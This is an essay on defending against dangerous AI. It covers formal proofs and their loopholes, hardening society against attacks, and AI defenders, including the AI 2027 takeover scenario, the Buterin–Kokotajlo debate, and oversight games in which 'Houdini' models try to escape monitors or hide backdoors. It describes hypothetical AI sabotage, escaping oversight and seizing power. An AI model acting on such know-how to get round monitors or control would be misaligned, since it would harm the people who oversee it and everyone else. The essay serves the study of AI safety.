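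Suppose an AI writes the software for a dam, and the specification requires the water to stay below 100 metres. According to the world model, the water rises by at most half a metre an hour with the gates closed, and falls whenever they are open. The software measures the level every hour, opens the gates if it is 99 metres or more, and otherwise closes them. If the level is below 99 metres at one check, it will be below 99.5 at the next. If it is between 99 and 99.5, the gates open and it falls. So water that starts below 99.5 metres stays below it for as long as the dam stands. This proof covers every sequence of weather that the model allows, while a year of successful tests would cover only that year's weather. The proof also holds whatever the AI's motives were.

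Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, through various kinds of testing to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They want level 8 or above for dangerous systems, because testers can miss a failure that a cleverer adversary finds. They compare AI with bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% a decade. But engineers developed that theory with many collapsed bridges to study, so the example supports using proofs but doesn't show that people can manage without failures to learn from.

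### Proofs became much cheaper in 2026

When these papers appeared, the main practical objection was the labour that proofs required. People had built seL4, an operating system kernel with proofs about its behaviour, but only with enormous effort. In mathematics, fifteen people needed six years to produce a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups, according to Han Yangmei's *AI写下近百万行代码* (2026), an article in China Science Daily. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof is about 15,000 pages long.

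The same article describes a Chinese team that used AI between January and August 2026 to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem and three others that build on it. In October, Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the whole classification in 24 days. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines in Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, so the computer check was also stricter than decades of human reading.

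Anthropic had already used dozens of agents to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A human effort to do the same had begun in 2024, and people expected it to take years. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and that humans guided the mathematics only with occasional short instructions. Nobody could read all of that, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard checked it by computer, using a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him after his own ran out of memory. Checking the proof took little computing compared with finding it, though it still took much more than a 300-line program on a laptop.

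These agents were following proofs that people had already written. A proof that some new control system is safe would have no such guide, although AI can also find new proofs, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. A harder problem is that today's strongest AIs are neural networks, whose workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify easily. They suggested using neural networks to discover methods and then rewriting those methods as ordinary programs. The advances of 2026 make it much more practical to verify the software around an AI, or a program it has written, than the AI itself.

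AI has verified a proof-checker, in response to an attack on the old one. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and the proof-checker Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a programming mistake in the kernel, the part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. A week-old copy of an independently written checker also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated mistake. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report. An AI specialised in computer security then found more mistakes in the kernel, but the independent checker caught all of those.

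By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura 2026) describes how Claude wrote one of them and proved that it can't accept a contradiction. A human expert supervised the work closely, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Having Claude write a checker departs from Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI mustn't do so, but the result may be safer than a checker written by people alone. The proof doesn't cover the compiler, the software that turns the checker into instructions for a computer, so the developers also made a version in a different programming language. An AI would then have to get a false proof past several unrelated programs.

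### Proving the wrong thing

Even a perfect checker establishes only that a proof matches the statement someone gave it. The dam's specification doesn't mention the town below, so the software could open the gates at 99 metres, flood the town and still satisfy the specification.

Mistakes of this kind are common even in mathematics, where statements are unusually precise. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Fermat's claim was about positive whole numbers, but Lean's "natural numbers" include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. The post also finds that for about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so.

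An AI could also exploit this on purpose. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a statement that looks like Goldbach's conjecture, and six checkers accepted a proof of it. The statement used a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 minus 20 equals 0. This let the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement was true, but it was not Goldbach's conjecture.

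In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the difficulty is fundamental, because a faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing, and they prove that this is in general even harder than the halting problem. CSER's reply applies here too, since defenders have to translate only a few particular rules and can choose simple ones. "Nobody logs in without a valid password" is fairly easy to write formally, but "Don't harm anyone" is harder because people disagree about what counts as harm and an action's effects can depend on almost anything. Dalrymple and colleagues warn against using an easily measured substitute for harm, because a powerful AI might find ways to satisfy the measure while still hurting people.

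### When the world departs from the model

The dam's proof also fails if a storm raises the water by a metre an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such doubts into the guarantee. Suppose the chance that the world departs from the model is at most 1 in 10,000 each day. The probability of staying safe for *n* days is then at least (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, which is 96% for one year but only 69% for ten. Somebody still has to estimate the daily chance, which is hardest for events that nobody has thought of. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories.

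Some critics think the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI would itself need a good model to carry out a complicated plan reliably, so a world too complex for the defenders to model would also hinder the AI. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the AI needs to understand only one route of attack that works, while the defenders' model has to cover every route.

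People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This works well for an operator with six buttons, since the software can be safe whichever one the operator presses, but badly for an AI that gives advice. A complete list of what people might do after reading the advice includes terrible things, so no proof will succeed, and a shorter list leaves out what a persuasive AI might manipulate people into doing.

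Hardware can also behave differently from its model. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the systems' chips. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that electrical interference changes the bits in the next row. The security proof remains valid, but it assumes that memory keeps its contents, and the attack makes that assumption false.

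Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs down to the chips and add sensors that erase the cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with the device. They admit that an attacker who can't take over a protected device could still set off its sensors to disable it. That could be nearly as bad as a takeover if the device controls a power station.

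## The case for hardening society instead of the machine

Proving that one AI's software is safe doesn't protect people from the next AI, or from a person who has learned from an AI how to make a weapon. Nielsen, the physicist who described how markets supply safety, therefore thinks people are concentrating on the wrong problem. Understanding how a virus evades the immune system helps doctors deliver gene therapies but could also help somebody make a worse virus, and quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would speed up both helpful and harmful discoveries. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the main danger is the power these discoveries give, whether a rogue AI uses it or an obedient AI gives it to a doomsday cult. If so, people have to make the world outside the machine safer.

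### Matches and fire codes

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen points out that people guard against house fires by protecting the surroundings, with building materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades, rather than by designing matches that can't burn houses.

This protection is expensive. Nielsen writes that the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, which is slightly too high because the figure includes fire damage. *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, 2017) puts the total cost at $328.5 billion, or 1.9% of GDP. Of this, $273.1 billion went on protection, including insurance and fire departments, which is about five times the $55.4 billion lost in deaths, injuries and damage.

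The cost of structural fires has shrunk relative to the economy, though by less than one published figure suggests. The University at Buffalo's *The total cost of structural fires in the United States is…* (2017) puts the 1980 cost at 7.6% of GDP. That figure seems to come from dividing a cost in 2014 dollars by GDP in 1980 dollars. Using the same year's dollars for both gives about 3%.

Fire is an imperfect comparison for AI. Manufacturers did make matches safer, by inventing ones that light only on the strip on the box, although cities still needed fire brigades. Unlike a hostile AI, fire also doesn't adapt. Even with fire codes, societies accept thousands of deaths a year, which is tolerable only because no ordinary fire can burn down a whole country.

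### Why guardrails might not last

A guardrail is a restriction that developers train into a model or place around it, such as a refusal to help with weapons. Nielsen expects guardrails to fail, partly because anyone with a model's weights can remove its guardrails by training it further. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly released language model to give dangerous biological help.

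Even if nobody could remove a guardrail, some organisations would build models without one. Armies want to know about weapons, and drug companies have good reasons to study dangerous viruses. Nielsen adds that developers who want a model to understand reality have a fixed target, while people will keep disagreeing about which truths are too dangerous to reveal.

Some guardrails are harder to remove by retraining than others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that removing harmful material from the training data can make a model ten times more resistant to such retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may make the model less useful. But this doesn't help if developers choose to leave the material in.

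Nielsen also makes the more controversial claim that alignment research may increase the danger. Training with human feedback made chatbots polite enough to become popular products, and their success helped start a race to build stronger ones. Nielsen would rather people strengthened institutions and defences outside the AI companies. The argument is a good one for doing more of this work, but a weaker one for doing less alignment research, because even a well-defended society would be safer if its AIs weren't looking for gaps in its defences. Nielsen agrees that AIs shouldn't go rogue, but considers this only part of the problem.

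### Changing a capability or adapting to it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known framework for this kind of protection. It describes five steps that lead to harm: a developer creates an AI capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Capability-modifying measures act on the first two steps by changing what AI can do or who can get it. Adaptation acts on the last three and takes as given which AIs exist and who has them. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

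Bernardi and colleagues want both kinds of measure, but expect the first to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Governments can supervise a few large laboratories, but supervising everyone who could eventually afford to train a dangerous model would be impractical and oppressive.

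Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign government. Bernardi and colleagues divide the possible adaptations into three types:

- *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company keeps its employees' contact details private, and governments make punishment more likely.
- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Software warns staff about suspicious emails, and the few people who can open the most sensitive files need a colleague's approval.
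- *Remedy* limits the damage after a theft. If the company has hidden some false designs among the real ones, for example, the buyer can't be sure which to trust.

The framework is less convincing for loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual version, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. One of their remedies is for governments to remove harmful AIs from important positions, which works only if governments are still in charge. One of their defences is to make sure that AIs do what people want, which is alignment.

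Later researchers have tried to measure how well prepared a society is. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) draws on Bernardi and colleagues' work and uses indicators of how vulnerable a society is, how well it can cope immediately after a shock, and how well it can adapt over the following years. Its first test case was Australia. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to companies that deploy AI agents and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. In their scheme, a company makes society more vulnerable if essential services come to depend on its agents, but it can also give customers tools to notice failures and recover from them. They warn that "resilience" could become a buzzword that shifts responsibility from AI companies to the people who live with their products.

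There is much less evidence that the defences work. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues called current efforts "uneven and largely untested". The UK AI Security Institute had awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, one of which is AI resilience.

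Hardening society is difficult partly because, as Bostrom observed of prevention generally, few will pay for something that benefits everyone. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives governments a more selfish reason to do it, since a country's gains from AI depend on what is left after it has paid for accidents, misuse and disruption.

### Defensive acceleration

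Buterin's plan to speed up defensive technologies, called d/acc, dates from his late 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about it. Bostrom had named a similar idea, "differential technological development", in 2002, according to Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). It means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Buterin puts more emphasis on decentralisation, because a defence that gives one government or company great power could itself become dangerous.

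Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), lists four main categories, with neurotechnology as an addition. These are examples of each:

| Category | Example of a defence |
|---|---|
| Biological | Cleaner indoor air, which carries fewer germs |
| Physical | Solar panels and batteries that keep a hospital running when the grid fails |
| Cyber | Cryptographic proofs that let people show they are over 18 without revealing who they are |
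| Information | Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post if people who usually disagree both find it helpful |

Buterin has argued that attackers can have the advantage in one area without the whole world becoming unsafe, because strong defences in other areas can compensate. That is sometimes true, but better ciphers won't stop a biological virus, and an attacker can choose the area with the weakest defences.

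### Protection against pandemics

Pandemics are probably the best case for hardening, because many of the same defences work whether a virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or an AI. These defences don't have to be perfect. If each infected person infects three others, a single case leads to 3^10, or about 59,000, new cases in the tenth round of infections. If cleaner air halves the number that each person infects, the tenth round will have about 58. If another measure halves it again, each person will infect 0.75 others on average and the outbreak will die out.

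DNA synthesis screening acts earliest. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is. Because some screening software is free, much of the cost is the time experts spend on suspicious orders. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the regulations of mid-2025 as incomplete and still in their infancy. Screening fails if a supplier somewhere doesn't do it, or if nobody has recognised that a sequence is dangerous. It also can't stop natural pandemics.

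Air filters remove germs without anyone having to identify them first. A portable filter for one room costs roughly $100 to $300, plus electricity and replacement parts. Hospitals often have good filtration, but most homes and schools don't. Filters are less useful when people talk face to face, and they don't stop diseases that spread by touch, food, water or insects.

Far-ultraviolet light also works against a wide range of germs. Older germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, but far-ultraviolet lamps can run while people are in the room because light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres barely penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes. The lamps cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars, and few buildings have them. Researchers are still studying the effects of long-term exposure and of the ozone the lamps produce. The light has most of the same limits as filtration,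 since it can't stop germs that spread through food, water or insects.

Vaccines protect people wherever they go, but they take longer to arrive. In 2020 Moderna gave a volunteer its COVID-19 vaccine about two months after scientists published the virus's genome, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days and drew up a $3.5 billion plan for 2022 to 2026. In August 2025, however, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Even 100 days would be too slow without other defences. If infections doubled every three days unchecked, one case could in theory become more than eight billion in that time. A vaccine for one disease would also do little against several new ones released together.

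People could go much further if they were frightened enough. Nielsen credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the observation that a high-security biological laboratory costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property. Both cost very roughly $1,000 a square foot. The comparison is partly a joke, and at that price 300 square feet for each of 340 million Americans would cost about $100 trillion, more than three times annual US economic output. But filters and lamps cost far less, and the example shows that it's physically possible to protect indoor spaces very thoroughly.

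Defenders may still fall behind. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers using biological weapons currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

### Threats with no defence

Hardening might also fail because some technology is too destructive for any society to withstand. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", published in 2019, holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless three features of today's world change enough. The three are that states can't reliably stop every small group that plans an atrocity, that there is no dependable way to solve global problems, and that among billions of people a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

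To illustrate the hypothesis, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out easy to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that a one-kilotonne explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. A major obstacle is the special material they need, which governments control fairly well. This obstacle exists partly by luck.

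Nielsen adds a thought experiment that challenges the fire analogy. On an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, ordinary fires can't burn, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and if someone learned enough chemistry to light the sand, the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't worked out the chemistry in detail, but the point doesn't depend on it. Fire codes work on Earth because people can put out most fires and build with materials that don't burn easily, and another technology might not allow similar defenses.

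In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen uses the term "dominant recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple methods of causing a catastrophe that would be extremely difficult to defend against in any environment. The only protection might be to avoid the research that leads to them. Biologists have already done this with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise these bacteria, and many who had been working towards creating them published a warning in *Science* and abandoned the work. Nobody knows whether a dominant recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen thinks one probably does and that a superintelligence could find it sooner, but admits that people with different expertise have very different intuitions about this.

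Speed matters even for threats that society can defend against. Bernardi and colleagues note that countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known. Suppose a serious new threat appears every five years and society needs ten years to harden itself against each one. Society will then be working on about two threats at any time. If AI speeds up discovery so that threats appear ten times as often, but institutions adapt no faster, society will have to work on about 20 at once.

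### Surveillance

Bostrom's solution to a vulnerable world is much stronger global governance, combined with policing that can stop almost anyone from preparing mass destruction. In one extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that lets "freedom officers" watch them. He presents this as something to consider if the danger is very likely and close. Nielsen thinks people should be extremely reluctant to accept it, because whoever runs the system would gain enormous power over everyone else.

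But hardening requires some surveillance, since people can't respond to an outbreak or a fire they haven't noticed. How intrusive this is depends on what the system observes. A smoke alarm protects a family without recording its conversations. In the 2023 notes, Nielsen proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving people very strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. Nielsen thinks this may be more achievable than provably safe AI, which doesn't help if somebody malicious builds an AI without the proofs.

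Parts of such a system are already under development. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a DNA company could have an order screened without revealing the sequence to the screener. Physicists have designed nuclear inspections that would let an inspector confirm a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. These methods protect particular secrets, but they don't settle who decides what counts as a threat, or what happens to a person the system wrongly accuses. Nielsen concedes that nobody yet knows how to build surveillance that reliably protects both safety and humane values.

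### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think hardening isn't enough

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that compulsory DNA screening and much better cybersecurity would make the world a little safer from a rogue superintelligence. But they expect even a massive effort to make little difference, and consider current efforts far too small. If American companies refused an order for DNA, the AI could offer a foreign laboratory more money. Today's AIs might fix many superficial flaws in the internet, but an AI intelligent enough to close every gap a superintelligence could find would almost certainly be dangerous itself.

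Their main objection is that any channel through which an AI can do good also lets it do harm. Even if people secured the internet and every DNA laboratory, the AI might start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. They think it would most likely use a route nobody had anticipated. They therefore believe the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

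This argument is much weaker when the threat is human terrorists, or an AI that is dangerous but not superintelligent, because closing the easiest routes may be enough to defeat them. It might also delay a superintelligence, since building a secret laboratory takes longer than ordering DNA, and somebody might notice the robots. But the delay would help only if people could still stop the AI once they noticed, and if it hadn't already found a faster route.

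## The case for relying on AI systems as defenders

People might not notice a secret laboratory in time, but another AI might. Some therefore argue that humans don't have to match a superintelligence, as long as other AIs of nearly equal ability defend them. Similarly, someone with no legal training can survive a lawsuit brought by a brilliant lawyer by hiring one who is nearly as good, provided they can trust the lawyer they hire.

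### When both sides have advanced AI

One detailed version of this argument responds to the *AI 2027* scenario. In the scenario's darker ending, an American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has made its AIs loyal, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the few survivors.

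In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario makes the attacker more capable but not the defenders. Cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029, yet people's defences against disease hardly improve. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters against disease by then.

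Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it by a further factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Someone with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population with no immunity. The combined factor of 18 would reduce that to about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. But Buterin's overall estimate is a factor of 10 to 20, and at 10 each case would still infect 1.5 others. A designed virus might also spread more easily than measles.

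Buterin accepts that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous even with all this. He hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. That works only if a failed attack would leave the AI worse off. If the survivors couldn't hurt it, it could try again.

These defences also depend on three conditions that Buterin sets out:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
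- Consensus-1 can't disable every country's defences at once by hacking them.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. On the second, he expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, because developers with good enough AI could find the flaws in a program before releasing it. If 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument that secure code is possible, but people would still have to install it everywhere before the attack.

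For the third condition, Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have the help of a "slightly less" superintelligent analyser. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. Equipping everyone in time would be very hard, so Buterin would settle for equipping politicians, civil servants and other important decision-makers first.

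### Surviving an attack and winning a war

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied to Buterin on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed that defences might prevent a single decisive strike and that the real events would probably be messier than the scenario, but he argued that surviving the strike wouldn't be enough to win the war. Even if France's power grid resisted superintelligent hacking, France would still have to beat a huge army of robots and drones. The United States and China, by far the largest economies, would both be producing them while their industries grew explosively.

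How much a lead in AI matters in such a war depends partly on how fast industry grows. Suppose two sides follow the same growth path, but the attacker is *L* months ahead and output doubles every *d* months. The attacker then produces 2^(*L*/*d*) times as much as the defender:

| Time for output to double | Attacker's advantage with a 3-month lead | Attacker's advantage with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
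| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

France would do worse than this, because it would also start with a smaller economy.

Kokotajlo thinks defenders six months behind the leader would probably lose, and would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of it. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought a six-month lag was fine because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. Davidson's view is much more plausible if output takes a year to double than if it takes a month. But this reasoning leaves out inventions, and a more capable attacker might think of a weapon the defenders hadn't considered.

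A more basic problem is that the scenario has no trustworthy second AI. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies buying, joining or crushing their rivals, while China's main developer races just as hard and also fails to make its AI loyal. He also expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Companies careful enough to have a loyal AI might therefore be too far behind to defend anyone with it.

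A commenter called abramdemski added that the defensive technology would come from AIs. If the best AIs were working together against people, they could fail to invent a crucial defence or supply a faulty one. To catch this, Davidson suggested that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train it not to do this again.

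Kokotajlo doubted that the evidence would persuade enough people. Outsiders can already list reforms that OpenAI could make to limit its power, but they don't agree that not making some of them proves bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden replied that a whole company demanding defences from its AI would have much more influence than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but expected the company's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to be suspicious.

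### Byrnes's objections

Three years earlier, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had raised more general doubts. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argued that powerful good AGIs (artificial general intelligences) would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust good AGIs enough, and the defenders may lack resources. They may also need to stop anyone from creating a bad AGI.

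Buterin's plan answers the first objection fairly well where one defence covers many attacks, as clean air does, but less well if there are many separate routes to a takeover. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, recommend several imperfect layers of defence, but warn that an attacker may need to win in only one area. They call this the "single domain theorem", although it's closer to a definition, since it covers only areas where winning is enough for a takeover.

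Defenders' odds improve with each layer of defense and worsen with each route they have to guard. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. But if there are five independent routes to a takeover and the defenders have a 90% chance of holding each, they have only a 59% chance of holding all five. Putting three such layers on every route would raise that chance to 99.5%. This assumes the defenders know every route, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

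The defences Buterin chooses require much less trust in AI. People don't have to trust the AI that designed an air filter, because they can measure how many particles get through. An AI that commands drones or decides which data centres to shut down is much harder to test, and anyone who controlled it could use it for a coup. So Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves. Kokotajlo also prefers this where it's possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour.

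The objection about resources is the same one Kokotajlo raises about France. Buterin answers that governments should spread advanced technology widely enough that nobody gets far ahead, and should stop assuming that one company or country with a well-behaved AI must win the race. Kokotajlo agrees that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous and that opposing openly released models has become riskier. But spreading the technology also gives it to people who want to attack, so it helps only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

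Byrnes's last objection is the hardest for Buterin to answer, because Buterin's plan accepts that dangerous AIs will exist and tries to make them survivable. Kokotajlo thinks that may be all right for weaker AIs, but not for the world's most powerful ones. Byrnes considered three extreme remedies and thought people were unlikely to carry out any of them. Forcibly preventing everyone from creating AGI would need a very powerful enforcer. Defending the world with friendly AIs that don't accept human correction would leave people unable to fix a mistake in those AIs. Building a massive defence system after an AI catastrophe would require a catastrophe that people can recover from.

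### When a defensive AI could lawfully act

A rogue AI can break the law, but a defensive AI that obeys its owners generally can't, because the owners would be liable. Otto and SammyDMartin compare five legal forms that a defensive AI could take:

| Form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | It has few legal powers outside its clients' own servers |
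| Police | Stop an AI that breaks the law | It must wait for a crime and stay within its own state |
| Army | Act against threats abroad | It normally can't act against its own citizens, and acting abroad could start a war |
| Security service | Carry out secret operations at home or abroad | Discovery could cause an international crisis |
| Sovereign | Do whatever the constitution allows a government to do | It would need political supervision or a democratic mandate |

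Whether a defender can intervene also depends on the AI's owner. A company that loses control of its AI can invite a defender into its computers, but an owner might not believe that the AI is dangerous, or might want it to take over. In that case, perhaps only a police AI could step in, and only after the other AI had broken a law. If an AI gained power entirely through legal persuasion and business deals, the police would have no grounds to act.

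Lawful defenders have some advantages, including public credibility, legal access to money and staff, and help from the authorities. Governments could also give them broader powers, but those powers would be dangerous if the defensive AI were disloyal or its owner used it against political opponents.

Much of Buterin's plan avoids these problems, since measures such as filtering the air in schools don't require police powers. The problems return when defenders have to shut down a rogue AI on somebody else's computers, especially in another country.

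### Checking the defender

An AI capable of resisting a superintelligence would be dangerous if it turned against the people it was protecting, so they would have to check that it was loyal. If it was too advanced for them to check, they might use another AI to check it, but they would then have to check that one too. This chain ends only if they reach an AI that people can check themselves. AI defence therefore needs at least partial success at alignment, whereas a cipher or a sealed room doesn't depend on an AI being loyal.

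One proposed solution is a chain. People check a weak AI, which checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often this would work. They had language models play four games between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" trying to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer.
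- In Debate, a judge hears two opposing debaters and decides who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping over five simulated months.

The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If one player is *D* points ahead of another, the weaker player's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400)), or about 9% for a gap of 400. The researchers also estimated how skill at each game changed with general ability. They estimated that if the final Houdini were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The estimated rates were lower for larger gaps.

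Adding links to the chain has limited benefit because every check has to succeed. Suppose the gap is 400 points and the game favours neither side. A single check works 9% of the time. With an intermediate AI halfway up, each Guard faces a gap of 200 points and wins 24% of the time, but both win only 6% of the time. If the game instead favours Guards by the equivalent of 400 points, a single check works 50% of the time, a chain of two works 58% and a chain of four works 52%. A chain is therefore useful mainly where catching a deception is easier than carrying it out, and even then, adding links eventually makes it less reliable.

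Engels and colleagues compare this with the American rule that a nuclear reactor's core must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage each year. Their games are a poor guide to the actual risk, because simulating an escape is very different from attempting a real one, and the hidden flaws in the code were often obvious to humans. Encouragingly, in Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. Developers might be able to design real oversight with the same property, although the Debate result assumes that the two debaters don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

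### Defenders that share the same mistakes

Several AI defenders can catch attacks that one would miss, but only if they make different mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether models make different mistakes, using 15 openly available models and five sets of true and false claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim.

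If each model accepts a fraction *p* of false claims and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both accept the same one with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Suppose two models are each wrong 25% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would be wrong 13% of the time. The researchers found this average correlation within a model family, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which in this example would reduce the shared errors only to 11%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% would reduce them to 7%.

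The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Both defenders in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing accurate defenders is more useful than buying them from different companies.

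Adding more models has a similar problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. At that correlation, nine judges are worth only about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are also becoming more similar as their abilities increase.

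Nobody in these experiments was trying to exploit the mistakes. A rogue AI could, and if its training data and methods were similar to the defenders', it could look for their blind spots by studying its own.

### Defenders that change sides

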